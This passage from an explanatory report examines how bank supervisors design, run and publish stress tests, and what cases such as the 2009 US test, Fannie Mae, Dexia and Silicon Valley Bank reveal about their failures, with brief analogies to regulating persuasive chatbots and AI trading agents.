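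The ECB set the 3 points somewhat above the losses banks had suffered in the past. Its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains that when national banking sectors in the EU lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years, the typical loss was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. The ECB could not reliably estimate how likely a given war was or how much damage it would do, but it knew how much capital banks had lost in earlier crises.

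The banks' scenarios varied widely and included military conflicts, sanctions, cyberattacks and interruptions to energy supplies. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. Eighty-six banks listed cyberattacks among the operational problems they would face. A single scenario written by the European Central Bank would have missed much of this variety.

The size of the shocks varied greatly too, and this is harder to interpret. If a bank needs an implausibly deep recession to lose 3 points of capital, it may be very safe, or its models may be insensitive to recessions. The ECB noted both possibilities and said the second would be a cause for concern. A developer would face the same ambiguity if it reported that only an implausibly persuasive chatbot could swing its simulated election. The electorate might be robust, or the simulated voters might be too hard to persuade.

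Most banks traced the path from events to losses sensibly, but the ECB found weaknesses. At some banks, loan losses moved in an unexpected direction, such as falling when conditions got worse. Several projected little strain on their ready cash despite assuming a large loss of capital. Some expected to keep growing through the crisis.

When the ECB asked the banks how they would limit the damage, 59% said they would suspend or cut dividends, 40% would sell loan portfolios or other assets, and 22% would raise new capital. From these answers, the ECB could also see a problem that no individual bank could. If forty banks try to sell loans in the same month, they will struggle to find buyers at the prices they assumed, even if each bank's plan looks reasonable in isolation.

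A reverse stress test is a poor way to set capital requirements because the supervisor chooses the loss in advance. The ECB said the exercise would not change its guidance on how much extra capital banks should hold. But poor work could count against a bank in the ECB's assessment of how well the bank is run, which can affect its binding capital requirement. Banks therefore have some reason to take the exercise seriously, but not much reason to argue about the 3 points.

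### Exercises without a pass mark

Supervisors also run exploratory exercises to learn about a risk, with no pass mark and no direct effect on capital. The Bank of England has made particular use of them.

The Bank of England's system-wide exercise, which finished in November 2024, involved about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and clearing houses. The Bank described a sudden shock to financial markets and asked each firm what it would do over the following days. It then compared the answers and found that some funds were counting on banks to lend them more against their government bonds than the banks said they would. Many firms also planned to sell corporate bonds, and too few planned to buy them.

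A pass mark would have made little sense here because the danger came from firms' incompatible plans, and no single firm had failed. It would also have given firms a reason to report the actions that made them look strongest, when the Bank wanted to know what they would really do.

The Bank of England's climate exercise, which ran from 2021 to 2022, asked the largest British banks and insurers to estimate their losses over thirty years if governments acted early on climate change, acted late or took no further action. The firms' estimates suggested that annual profits would be roughly 10% to 15% lower on average, but their methods and results differed widely, and nobody had thirty years of comparable losses to check them against. The Bank therefore set no pass mark and decided not to use the exercise to set capital requirements, treating it instead as a way to improve the firms' methods.

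### A weak input with many users

The Bank based its climate scenarios on those of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors. Many other authorities and banks also use the NGFS scenarios because few of them could build a model of the world's climate and economy on their own.

These scenarios need a damage function, a formula that converts a rise in temperature into lost economic output. For its November 2024 scenarios, the NGFS adopted an estimate from a paper published in *Nature* that year by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz. They projected that climate change would leave average incomes 19% lower by mid-century than they would otherwise be.

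Other researchers then found that the results depended heavily on faulty economic data for one country, Uzbekistan. Leaving it out reduced the projected loss for the end of the century under high emissions from 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. A corrected version puts the mid-century loss at about 17%, with more uncertainty. The mid-century estimate changed much less than the criticism of the end-of-century estimate might suggest.

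The Bank of England had finished its climate exercise before the NGFS adopted this estimate. But a bank that used the 2024 scenarios could have checked every line of its own calculations without finding the problem. A supervisor might also have been reassured when ten banks reported similar losses, even though all ten had relied on the same formula. AI developers could easily have the same problem if they all took their estimate of how persuasive chatbots are from one experiment, or used the same language model to simulate voters.

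### AI agents that act alike

A supervisor may also want to study shared inputs as a danger in themselves. In 2026 the Bank of England committed to simulating AI agents that act alike in financial markets. These agents are AI systems that can make and carry out decisions, such as trades, with little human involvement.

If many firms build their agents on the same few AI models, the agents may respond to bad news in the same way. If each one sells when prices fall by 5%, the first sales push prices down further, and the agents that had been waiting then sell too. To a firm that tested its agent in a market where everyone else behaved normally, the rule would look like a sensible way to limit losses.

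Supervisors have records of human traders selling in a panic, but they have very little data on markets full of AI agents. They would have to assume how similar the agents are and how quickly they react, much as the modeller in the first section had to assume how many neighbours it takes to change a voter's mind.

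## Who runs the test, and how much is the bank told?

Once a supervisor has chosen a scenario, the supervisor, the banks, or both can calculate its effect on each bank. The Fed does the calculation itself, while in the EU-wide test the banks do it and supervisors question their answers. If both sides do it, the supervisor can compare the results. The choice affects who can bias the result and who can notice the bias.

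### Dividing the work

The Federal Reserve runs its test with 21 component models. In its 2025 proposal to publish them, it lists independence from the banks' own projections among its principles. A bank therefore can't choose the default rate that the test assumes for its company loans. But the bank supplies the data, often loan by loan, and could make a weak borrower look sound in it. Examiners can check the data against the bank's files, and an odd figure tends to stand out because all the banks fill in the same forms.

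The Fed's own errors are harder to catch. If its model is too lenient about one kind of loan, it is too lenient at every bank, so comparing banks won't reveal the mistake. While the models were secret, hardly anyone outside the Fed could find it.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU-wide test, sets a common method that each bank applies using its own models. A bank knows its borrowers better than any supervisor does, but it also has many chances to choose estimates that produce a milder result. The invented bank from earlier lost $14 billion on its $350 billion of company loans, with a default rate of 8% and a loss given default of 50%. The bank itself might estimate 7% and 45%, which could also be reasonable, and it would then lose only $11 billion and its lowest capital ratio would be 0.3 points higher.

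European supervisors look for this kind of bias by comparing each bank's figures with those of its peers and with the results of their own models, and they can press a bank to revise its figures. They will probably catch a bank whose figures are very different from the others', but comparing banks with their peers helps little if they are all biased in the same direction. The EBA has taken over some of the projections from the banks. Since the 2023 test, for example, a central model has projected their fee income.

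US law also requires the largest banks to run their own tests using the Fed's scenario. If a bank projects a loss of $11 billion and the Fed projects $14 billion, the gap may reveal a mistake on either side, though only a real recession could show who was closer. For years the Fed also judged how well each bank planned its capital, and it could restrict payouts to shareholders if the planning was poor. It gave up that power in 2020 and left the review of capital planning to ordinary examinations, as Barr (2025) recounts in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. The Fed's figures alone now determine the stress capital buffer.

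The comparison is most useful when the two estimates are independent. Suppose each is typically wrong by $4 billion, for unrelated reasons. Their average is then typically wrong by only about $2.8 billion, because the errors partly cancel. If the bank has simply copied the Fed's model, the average is still typically wrong by $4 billion, and the perfect agreement makes it look more reliable than it is. Banks have a good reason to copy, since it is the Fed's estimate that costs them money.

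### The case for secrecy

In his September 2025 speech at the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, Barr compared publishing the models to handing out the questions before an exam. He had been the Fed's head of supervision and had worked at the Treasury on the first stress test in 2009.

Suppose the Fed's model assumes that loans to restaurants and loans to water companies both lose 4% of their value in the recession, while a bank's own records suggest that restaurant loans would lose 8%. Restaurants also pay more interest. If the bank moves $50 billion of lending from water companies to restaurants, it expects to lose $4 billion in a recession instead of $2 billion, but the Fed still projects $2 billion. The bank earns more interest, and its capital requirement doesn't rise. A bank that hasn't seen the model would have to guess that this was possible.

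Other banks would notice the same opportunity. Flannery (2019), in *Transparency and Model Evolution in Stress Testing*, argues that they would all expand the loans whose risk the Fed underestimates, making the whole system less diversified. He points to how banks responded to older capital rules, which were public. Before 2008, mortgage securities with the top credit rating had a very low risk weight, and he thinks this almost certainly affected how many of them banks held. Unused credit lines that lasted less than a year once had a risk weight of zero, so banks offered many 364-day lines.

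These examples show that banks respond to published rules, although a single risk weight is much easier to exploit than 21 connected models. The Federal Reserve's own staff warn in a memo to the Board, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), that disclosure could contribute to a "model monoculture", in which banks adopt the Fed's view of risk along with its blind spots.

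An AI developer could game the test even more easily than a bank could. If it had a copy of the regulator's simulated voters, it could train its chatbot until it no longer changed their opinions, though the chatbot might still persuade real people as well as before.

Barr's other main concern is that banks will send comments about a model that makes their requirements too high but keep quiet about one that makes them too low. If the Fed corrects only the errors it hears about, requirements will fall year after year, even if every correction is right. He also fears that a slow comment process would leave the models out of date, as happened with the published test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Publication is also hard to reverse, because banks would still know the equations if the Fed stopped publishing them.

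### The case for openness

Secrecy means that a bank may have to hold billions of dollars more capital because of a calculation it cannot check. US agencies normally have to publish a draft of any binding rule and consider public comments on it. The banks argue that the Fed should have to do the same for its scenarios and models, since they determine a legal requirement.

The banks also have a point about accuracy. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, describes a study in which the economist Paul Kupiec applied six different stress test models to 14 banks. Depending on the model, between zero and six banks ran short of capital, and the total shortfall ranged from nothing to more than $900 billion. The Forum cautions that his models were much simpler than the Fed's, so the real uncertainty may be smaller. Still, reasonable modellers can evidently disagree by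 a lot, which is a good reason to let outsiders examine the modelling choices. The first public comments on the Fed's scenario had already identified missing details and a misprinted equation.

Publishing the model used in a stress test can reveal that it is too lenient on banks, as well as too harsh. If the model is secret, the public has no way of knowing about such leniency, even though it might have to pay for a rescue.

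The argument about planning seems weaker. The Clearing House, a banking group that asked the Fed in 2018 to disclose all its formulas, said that more certainty would increase lending. Flannery takes this to mean that banks hold extra capital in case the test goes badly, and would like to use it for more business. But he finds little sign of large surprises. Only 6 of the 35 banks tested in 2018 had to reduce their planned payouts after seeing the results, and only 2 of 18 did in 2019. The banks may have predicted their results well, or they may have held so much extra capital that a bad result didn't matter.

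Barr agrees that banks would hold less extra capital if they knew the models, but he considers this a drawback. This disagreement is about whether large banks have too much capital, which better models would not settle.

In the same speech, Barr proposed that the Fed keep its models secret but set buffers by a published rule instead of calculating them from the test results. Most banks would get a 2.5% buffer, and the most important ones would need more capital for the risks in their trading. The legal reason for publishing the models would then disappear, and the Fed could test several scenarios without changing any bank's requirement. Barr acknowledges that requirements would reflect each bank's particular risks less closely, and he would let the Fed impose individual requirements in exceptional cases.

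I think the real conflict is that it is hard to keep a model secret while using it to impose large costs on a company. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it restricted a chatbot because of a simulation the developer wasn't allowed to see.

### From the lawsuit to the new rules

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek comments on its models and scenarios. Banking groups sued the Fed soon afterwards, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*, and demanded a formal right to comment on the scenarios. They also complained that opaque models were producing volatile results (Hintze, 2026). Barr says the Fed made the announcement in response to litigation it expected. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded him as head of supervision, supported the reforms but was disappointed that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable"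 (quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*).

The Fed published its detailed proposal on 24 October 2025. It released the models' equations, variables and coefficients, their assumptions and limitations, its reasons for choosing them, and the alternatives it had considered. It also proposed to publish this documentation every year and to respond to substantive comments on any "material" change before using it.

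The staff memo defines a material change as one that could move any bank's lowest CET1 ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or all the banks' ratios by an average of at least 0.1. At the invented bank, 0.2 points is $2 billion, and raising the default rate on its company loans from 8% to 9.2% would be enough. But only a new model or a "conceptual change" to an existing one counts as a model change, so the Fed could probably re-estimate a model with new data without waiting for comments. This would reduce the danger that the models become outdated, though a new kind of risk may well need a new kind of model.

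The proposal also changed the models. In his dissent, Barr calculated that the new models of credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about 1 percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected a new revenue model to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relied on the industry's estimates of some income and costs, which gave banks an incentive to make those estimates optimistic. If he is right, the banks would regain some of the influence over the result that the Fed had taken from them by running its own models.

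The final rules of September 2026 are largely the same as the proposals, according to 鲍. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Bowman had highlighted two new provisions that came from public comments. The Fed also opened a consultation on how to model income other than interest, so that its projections would better reflect the different ways banks make money.

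Two industry groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, welcomed the rules, saying openness would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital. In an April 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters had accused the Fed of letting banks choose the questions in their own exam.

### Could banks already predict the results?

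If banks could predict their results while the models were secret, secrecy protected less than its defenders thought. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) studied the eighteen banks that took part in the Fed's 2012, 2013 and 2014 tests. They compared each bank's projected loss on each type of loan from one year's test to the next.

The correlation was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013, and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. These figures are less surprising than they look. A bank with ten times as many mortgages as another will usually have much larger mortgage losses every year, however bad the model is. Loss rates, which are losses divided by the amount lent, are a fairer test:

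| Type of loan | Correlation, 2012 and 2013 | Correlation, 2013 and 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Companies | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| All types together | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Loss rates became more predictable for every type of loan in the study, but predictions based on the previous year's figures would still have had large errors for company loans. The Fed's 2013 projection that Goldman Sachs would lose 49.8% of its few company loans is an outlier that lowers some of these correlations. Without it, the correlations for all loan types together rise to 0.84 and 0.90.

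The 2014 test also included a milder recession, so Glasserman and Tangirala could compare two scenarios. Each scenario specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have affected different loans differently. Yet the harsher losses were almost exactly a scaled-up version of the milder ones. At Bank of America, losses on every type of loan were a little more than 25% higher in the harsher scenario. On average, a straight line fitted to a bank's milder loss rates explained 96% of the variation in its harsher ones. The researchers suspected that the testing process had produced this pattern and that real losses would be less regular. A supervisor who adds a second scenario therefore learns little if it is only a milder or harsher version of the first.

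Investors did not seem to learn much from the 2014 results either. The correlation between a bank's projected loss rate and the unexpected change in its share price the next day was only 0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the Fed announced other news at the same time, including that it had rejected Citigroup's capital plan because of weaknesses in the bank's internal processes.

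Flannery disputes the conclusion that the tests had stopped being informative. A large projected loss can be good news if investors expected a larger one, so he and his colleagues measured how far share prices moved in either direction. The announcements moved prices unusually far in every round up to 2018. The method shows that investors learned something, but can't easily show whether they learned it from the loss estimates or the Fed's decisions about payouts.

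A bank with a stable portfolio could probably predict its result fairly well without seeing the models. This weakens the banks' complaint about uncertainty, but it doesn't show that publication is harmless. To exploit the test, a bank needs to know how its result would change if it held different assets. Last year's result is much less useful for that, whereas the bank can calculate the change directly from the published equations.

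### Have banks gamed the test?

In Barr's best example, some banks in the late 2010s bought what he calls "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession similar to the Fed's scenario. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession was very unlikely.

Suppose a bank pays $20 million for a three-month contract that pays $2 billion if share prices halve. Share prices halve in the test, so the bank's projected loss falls by almost $2 billion. In a real downturn, prices might fall slowly and the contract could expire before it paid anything. A new contract would then cost far more, because investors would no longer think a crash was unlikely. According to Barr, real hedges of this kind reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars until supervisors dealt with them.

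Banks did this without knowing the Fed's equations, because knowing the general shape of the scenario was enough. Barr takes this as evidence that they would do more of it with full information, which seems right. It is also evidence that secrecy didn't prevent gaming, and that examiners could catch at least some of it by looking at what banks had bought.

Evidence from ordinary lending is less clear. Flannery reviews several studies of whether banks changed their loans in response to the tests. Two of them, using data from 2013 to 2015 and from 2013 to 2016, looked at the gap between the Fed's capital estimates and the banks' own. If banks were shifting towards loans that the Fed treated leniently, this gap should have helped to predict which loans grew. Neither study found that it did.

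Other researchers found that tested banks cut their lending to small businesses. Cortés and colleagues (2018), whose study Flannery considers the most complete, found that the cuts were deepest in counties where the banks had no branches, and that smaller banks made up the difference. Banks thus seem to respond to the overall cost of being tested. None of these studies can show what banks would do with the published models, because all the data come from years when the models were secret.

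The timing of publication matters too. For the 2026 test, the Fed published its proposed scenario on 24 October 2025 but used banks' balance sheets from 31 December, so banks had two months to sell assets that would do badly in the scenario. The test of their trading positions was harder to game, because the Fed used the positions they held on 17 October, a week before publication.

The Fed proposed to move the starting date for later tests to 30 September and publish each scenario around 15 October, which would close this gap. A bank could still prepare for the models, which will mostly stay the same from year to year.

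### Who checks the Fed's models?

The Fed has staff who validate its models, and in 2012 it set up a council of outside academics to advise on the process. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the arrangements in 2016. It found that the Fed had concentrated on the risk in individual models and had not managed the risk of the whole system of models in the same way.

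This matters because errors can add up. Suppose 16 models are each typically wrong by $2 billion for the invented bank. If the errors are unrelated, many cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about $8 billion, or 0.8 points of the capital ratio. If they all go in the same direction, the total is wrong by $32 billion, or 3.2 points, which is as large as the bank's entire fall in the original example. A validator who examined each model separately could approve all 16 without discovering whether the errors were closer to being unrelated or to all going in the same direction.

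The GAO recommended that the Fed measure the uncertainty in its final capital ratios and report it to the Board, which would decide how much to tolerate. The Fed generally agreed. In 2019 it published a policy statement on how it develops and validates its models, and its 2025 documentation describes each model's limitations. But the published results still give each bank's lowest ratio without a margin of error. In the 2026 test, First Citizens' ratio fell to 6.7%, and readers cannot tell from the results whether 5.7% would have been almost as consistent with the evidence.

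Outsiders can now look for errors, but they have unequal resources and motives. A large bank employs modellers, has detailed data on its own loans, and could save billions by finding a mistake that raises its capital requirement. An academic who suspects that the Fed is too lenient can read the same equations, but doesn't have the confidential loan data needed to run them on a real bank.

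## Have stress tests found weak banks in time?

Outsiders who cannot rerun a stress test can still check its results against what later happened to the banks. The record is mixed. In 2009, US supervisors identified ten large banks that needed more capital and made them get it. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their test up to the year they collapsed, several European banks needed a rescue within months of passing, and Silicon Valley Bank failed before the Fed had tested it.

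### The 2009 test

In early 2009, during the financial crisis, investors could not tell which US banks would survive. Official capital ratios were little help, because the 19 largest banking companies had all exceeded the legal minimum at the end of 2008. The Fed and other supervisors therefore estimated how much more capital each company would need to get through a two-year recession worse than forecasters expected. They published the results for each bank, although supervisors normally keep their examinations confidential.

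The banks made the first loss estimates, and the supervisors checked them against their own benchmarks. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the 19 companies would lose $599 billion over the two years, including 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Earnings would absorb about $363 billion.

Ten of the 19 banks were short of capital at the end of 2008, by $185 billion in total. By May 2009 they had sold assets, exchanged other kinds of shares for common shares and earned more than the scenario assumed, which cut the shortfall to $75 billion. Bank of America accounted for $33.9 billion of that. Nine of the ten had enough capital by the November deadline, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, took another $3.8 billion from the Treasury.

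The scenario was only roughly right. It assumed unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, while house prices fell by 22% and then 7%. Unemployment actually averaged 9.3% and 9.6%, so in the first year it was higher than in a scenario meant to be harsh. House prices fell by only a few percent each year.

Telling the public that a bank is $33.9 billion short could easily start a run on it. Judge argues that supervisors were willing to take this risk because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise enough from investors. Without such money, a supervisor who expects bad results has a reason to run a mild test or keep the results private. An AI regulator whose only remedy is to block a popular product may be similarly reluctant to look for problems.

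Fed policy was also calming investors in 2009. The Fed had cut interest rates almost to zero and was lending on a huge scale, so nobody can say how much of the recovery in confidence came from the published test results.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from US lenders or guarantee them against default. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of mortgages. Congress had ordered a stress test for them in 1992, and their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), took almost ten years to build it. When the test took effect in 2002, three prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

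Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more than enough capital to pass their regulator's stress test in all 24 quarters that it was in force. On 6 September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

The test could have failed because OFHEO chose too mild a scenario or because its model underestimated the losses in any given scenario. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) separated the two by giving the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates. The paper focused on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. At the end of 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5% of these loans would default within two years, but about 2% did. The test would therefore have failed even with a perfect scenario.

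OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of their home's price were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the ratio in recent data was 16. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the same equations every quarter, the forecast errors after 2006 fell by about half. They then added information such as credit scores, local unemployment and local house prices.

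They also calculated how much capital each version would have required under OFHEO's own scenario. The legal minimum for these guarantees was 0.45% of the loans, or $900 for a $200,000 mortgage.

| Version of the model | When projected losses exceed the minimum | Projected losses at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
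| Re-estimated, with added information | second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

With the original model, the warning came in the same quarter as the takeover. The best version would have given more than a year's notice. But Frame and colleagues chose the extra information after the crisis, when they knew what had gone wrong, and a modeller in 2006 might have chosen differently. Re-estimating the old equations required no such hindsight and would still have produced the warning three quarters earlier.

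The scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices fell by 11% from their peak, compared with almost 18% in reality, and they rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before falling. Mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so OFHEO assumed good conditions for the period when new loans were riskiest. When run with the real fall in prices, the best version of the model shows too little capital in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

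Even the improved test has a serious flaw, because it covers only loans the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. The improved test would have shown both companies to be healthy for years, and then suddenly in need of much more capital. They would have had to raise it or cut back their business just as the housing market was falling, which could have made the crisis worse. Including future loans requires guessing their number and risk, and for that reason government auditors advised OFHEO against it in 2002.

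Frame and colleagues suggest that OFHEO may have kept the model unchanged because the law required it to publish every equation, so any material change had to go through a cumbersome rule-making process. This is the precedent behind Barr's fear that public models become outdated.

### Europe in 2010 and 2011

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010. Seven failed, with a combined capital shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. By the end of November, Ireland had agreed to an €85 billion rescue package, with €35 billion set aside for its banks.

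The new European Banking Authority ran the next test in July 2011. Eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a capital ratio of 10.4% after the hypothetical recession, more than double the 5% pass mark. Three months later, Dexia could no longer borrow enough to keep going. Belgium bought its Belgian retail bank, and the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments guaranteed its debts. The Spanish bank Bankia also passed. Spain nationalised it in May 2012, and the bank asked the government for €19 billion.

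The tests largely left out the danger investors feared most, that a government such as Greece's would not repay its debts. In 2010, supervisors assumed losses on the government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on the larger amounts that banks planned to keep until maturity. Neither test included a Greek default. European governments were publicly insisting that there would be none, so an official scenario with one would have been awkward to publish.

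Acharya, Engle and Pierret's *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* compared US and European stress tests with a method based on share prices and other public market data. Both approaches projected similar losses, but the official tests required much less capital. The paper attributes the difference to risk weights, which can be very low for assets that turn out to be dangerous and were usually zero for European government bonds.

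Suppose a bank has €500 billion of assets with an average risk weight of 20%, which gives it €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it has €10 billion of capital, its risk-weighted capital ratio is a comfortable 10%. But that capital is only 2% of its total assets, so a 2% fall in their value would wipe it out. A stress test that estimates losses well can still require too little capital if it uses risk weights that understate the risk of some assets.

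Dexia also relied heavily on short-term borrowing, which a test of capital does not measure directly. A bank can have enough capital on paper and still run out of cash when its lenders refuse to renew their loans.

The data from the 2011 test were more useful than its pass marks. The Authority published thousands of figures for each bank, including its holdings of each country's government bonds, so an analyst who expected Greece to default could work out which banks would suffer. In December 2011 the Authority demanded a higher capital ratio of 9% and counted the fall in the market value of government bonds. This raised the capital shortfall to about €115 billion, 46 times the shortfall found in July.

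Ireland's experience supports Judge's argument about public money. In March 2011, with the rescue package in place, the Irish central bank ran a much harsher test of four domestic banks, including the two that had passed in 2010. It found that the four banks needed €24 billion, and the money was available.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to technology companies and held their deposits. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers raised money from investors, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. At the end of 2022 it had a CET1 ratio of 12%, compared with an average of 10% at similar-sized US banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. But about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers could lose that money if the bank failed.

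Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. SVB's largest group of bonds would lose roughly 6% of its value for each percentage point rise in rates. Accounting rules let the bank record these bonds at their original cost as long as it intended to keep them until maturity. By the end of 2022, their market value was about $15 billion below that cost, more than SVB's $13.7 billion of CET1 capital.

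On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the day after. California's bank regulator closed it on the morning of 10 March. The failure cost the national deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

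SVB had never taken the Fed's stress test when it failed. Congress loosened the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and the Fed loosened them further in 2019 and gave growing banks a long time to adjust. SVB's first test was due in 2024. The Fed acknowledged in its review of the failure that SVB would have taken one every year from 2020 under the older rules. SVB also no longer had to run its own annual stress test after 2018.

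The older rules might not have caught the problem, because the Fed's scenarios had low or falling interest rates. The severe scenario in the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) keeps the three-month rate near zero throughout and lowers the ten-year rate to 0.75%. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Scenarios* for 2020 were similar. By early March 2023, the actual three-month rate was nearly 5% and the ten-year rate about 4%. SVB's bonds would have gained value in the 2022 scenario. That year's added market shock did include rising long-term rates, but it applied only to banks with large trading businesses, which SVB did not have.

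Other parts of the older rules look more useful. SVB's own stress tests would have had to cover risks specific to the bank. SVB would also have had to count losses on the bonds it might sell before maturity, which would have lowered its CET1 ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, a level that still looks safe. The clearest warning would have come from a rule requiring banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Federal Reserve calculated that SVB would have been about 9% short of this requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. These figures are only estimates, because SVB might have run itself differently under stricter rules.

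SVB could see its exposure to interest rates in its own model, without an official test. The model estimated how much the bank's value to its shareholders would change if rates rose, and the estimated change had exceeded SVB's internal limits on and off since 2017.

The calculation depends on how long customers will leave their money in the bank. When rates rise, a deposit that pays almost no interest becomes more valuable to the bank, since replacing it would be expensive. This partly makes up for the fall in bond prices, but only if the customers stay. Imagine a bank with $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and an internal limit of $2.5 billion on the loss from a one-point rise in rates:

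| Assumed average life of deposits | Loss on bonds | Gain on deposits | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $6.0bn | $2.7bn | $3.3bn |
| 5 years | $6.0bn | $4.5bn | $1.5bn |

The bank is over its limit if it assumes three years but comfortably within it if it assumes five, so it can end the breach by changing that one assumption, without selling any bonds.

SVB did much the same in April 2022. After repeatedly exceeding its limits, it lengthened the assumed life of its deposits, citing work by a consultant and its own staff. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* calls the change poorly supported, partly because many of the deposits were new and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. The change brought the bank back within its limits only briefly. Between March and July, SVB also removed the contracts that protected its income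 against rising rates.

SVB treated its test of cash withdrawals the same way. From July 2022, it had to hold enough easily sold assets to pass this test, and it repeatedly failed. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short over a 30-day horizon. In October it changed two sets of assumptions, which reduced the amount it needed by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to examine it in 2023.

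When the supervisors began that review, their worst case added $27 billion to SVB's assumed withdrawals over 30 days. Customers took out more than $40 billion in one day. The supervisors had correctly suspected that the assumptions were too optimistic, but they still underestimated how quickly customers could withdraw their money.

SVB did not compare its interest-rate model's predictions with later results. The model predicted that the bank's interest income would rise with rates, but in late 2022 it fell. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review blames SVB's managers first, but also supervisors who recognised many of the weaknesses and spent too long collecting more evidence. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

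The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports the view that ordinary supervision was more likely to catch SVB's problems than the special rules for large banks. The evidence mostly supports this. An examiner would have learned more by asking why SVB had suddenly assumed its deposits would last longer than by running the Fed's recession scenario again. A developer that simulates an electorate could likewise respond to a bad result by assuming that its simulated voters should be harder to persuade.

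### What investors learned and what banks changed

Four cases can show how a test fails, but not how often, so researchers have looked for effects across many banks. Some have checked whether share prices moved when supervisors announced results, since investors who already knew the results would have no reason to trade on them.

Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, studied the 19 companies in the 2009 test. Investors had already largely worked out which ones would need capital, but not how much. Share prices at banks with larger capital gaps than expected fell relative to those of the others. The later US announcements that Flannery reviewed also moved prices.

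Price movements can't show that what investors learned was true. Dexia's excellent result was also news.

Capital requirements have clearer effects on lending. In *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, Gropp and colleagues (2019) compared the European banks that had to reach the 9% ratio after December 2011 with similar banks that did not. The affected banks improved their ratios by reducing their risk-weighted assets rather than raising capital. They lent less to companies and households, and firms that depended on them invested less and grew more slowly.

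A bank can raise its capital ratio by adding capital or by cutting its risk-weighted assets. If it has €8 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, it can get from 8% to 9% by raising €1 billion or by shedding about €11 billion of assets. Shedding assets may suit its shareholders better, but it is worse for the economy if every bank does it during a recession. The 2009 US test avoided some of this by telling each bank how many dollars of capital to add, so a bank could not meet its target merely by cutting its lending.

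The cuts in US small-business lending that Cortés and colleagues found were not necessarily harmful, because they could have removed bad loans or good ones. To decide whether the tests made banks safer overall, researchers would need to know how many bank failures the tests prevented, and there have been too few severe crises to estimate that.

### Why survival proves little

If severe recessions arrive at random, about once every fifteen years, the chance of going ten years without one is about 50%. A worthless annual stress test would therefore have about the same chance of going a decade without a visible mistake.

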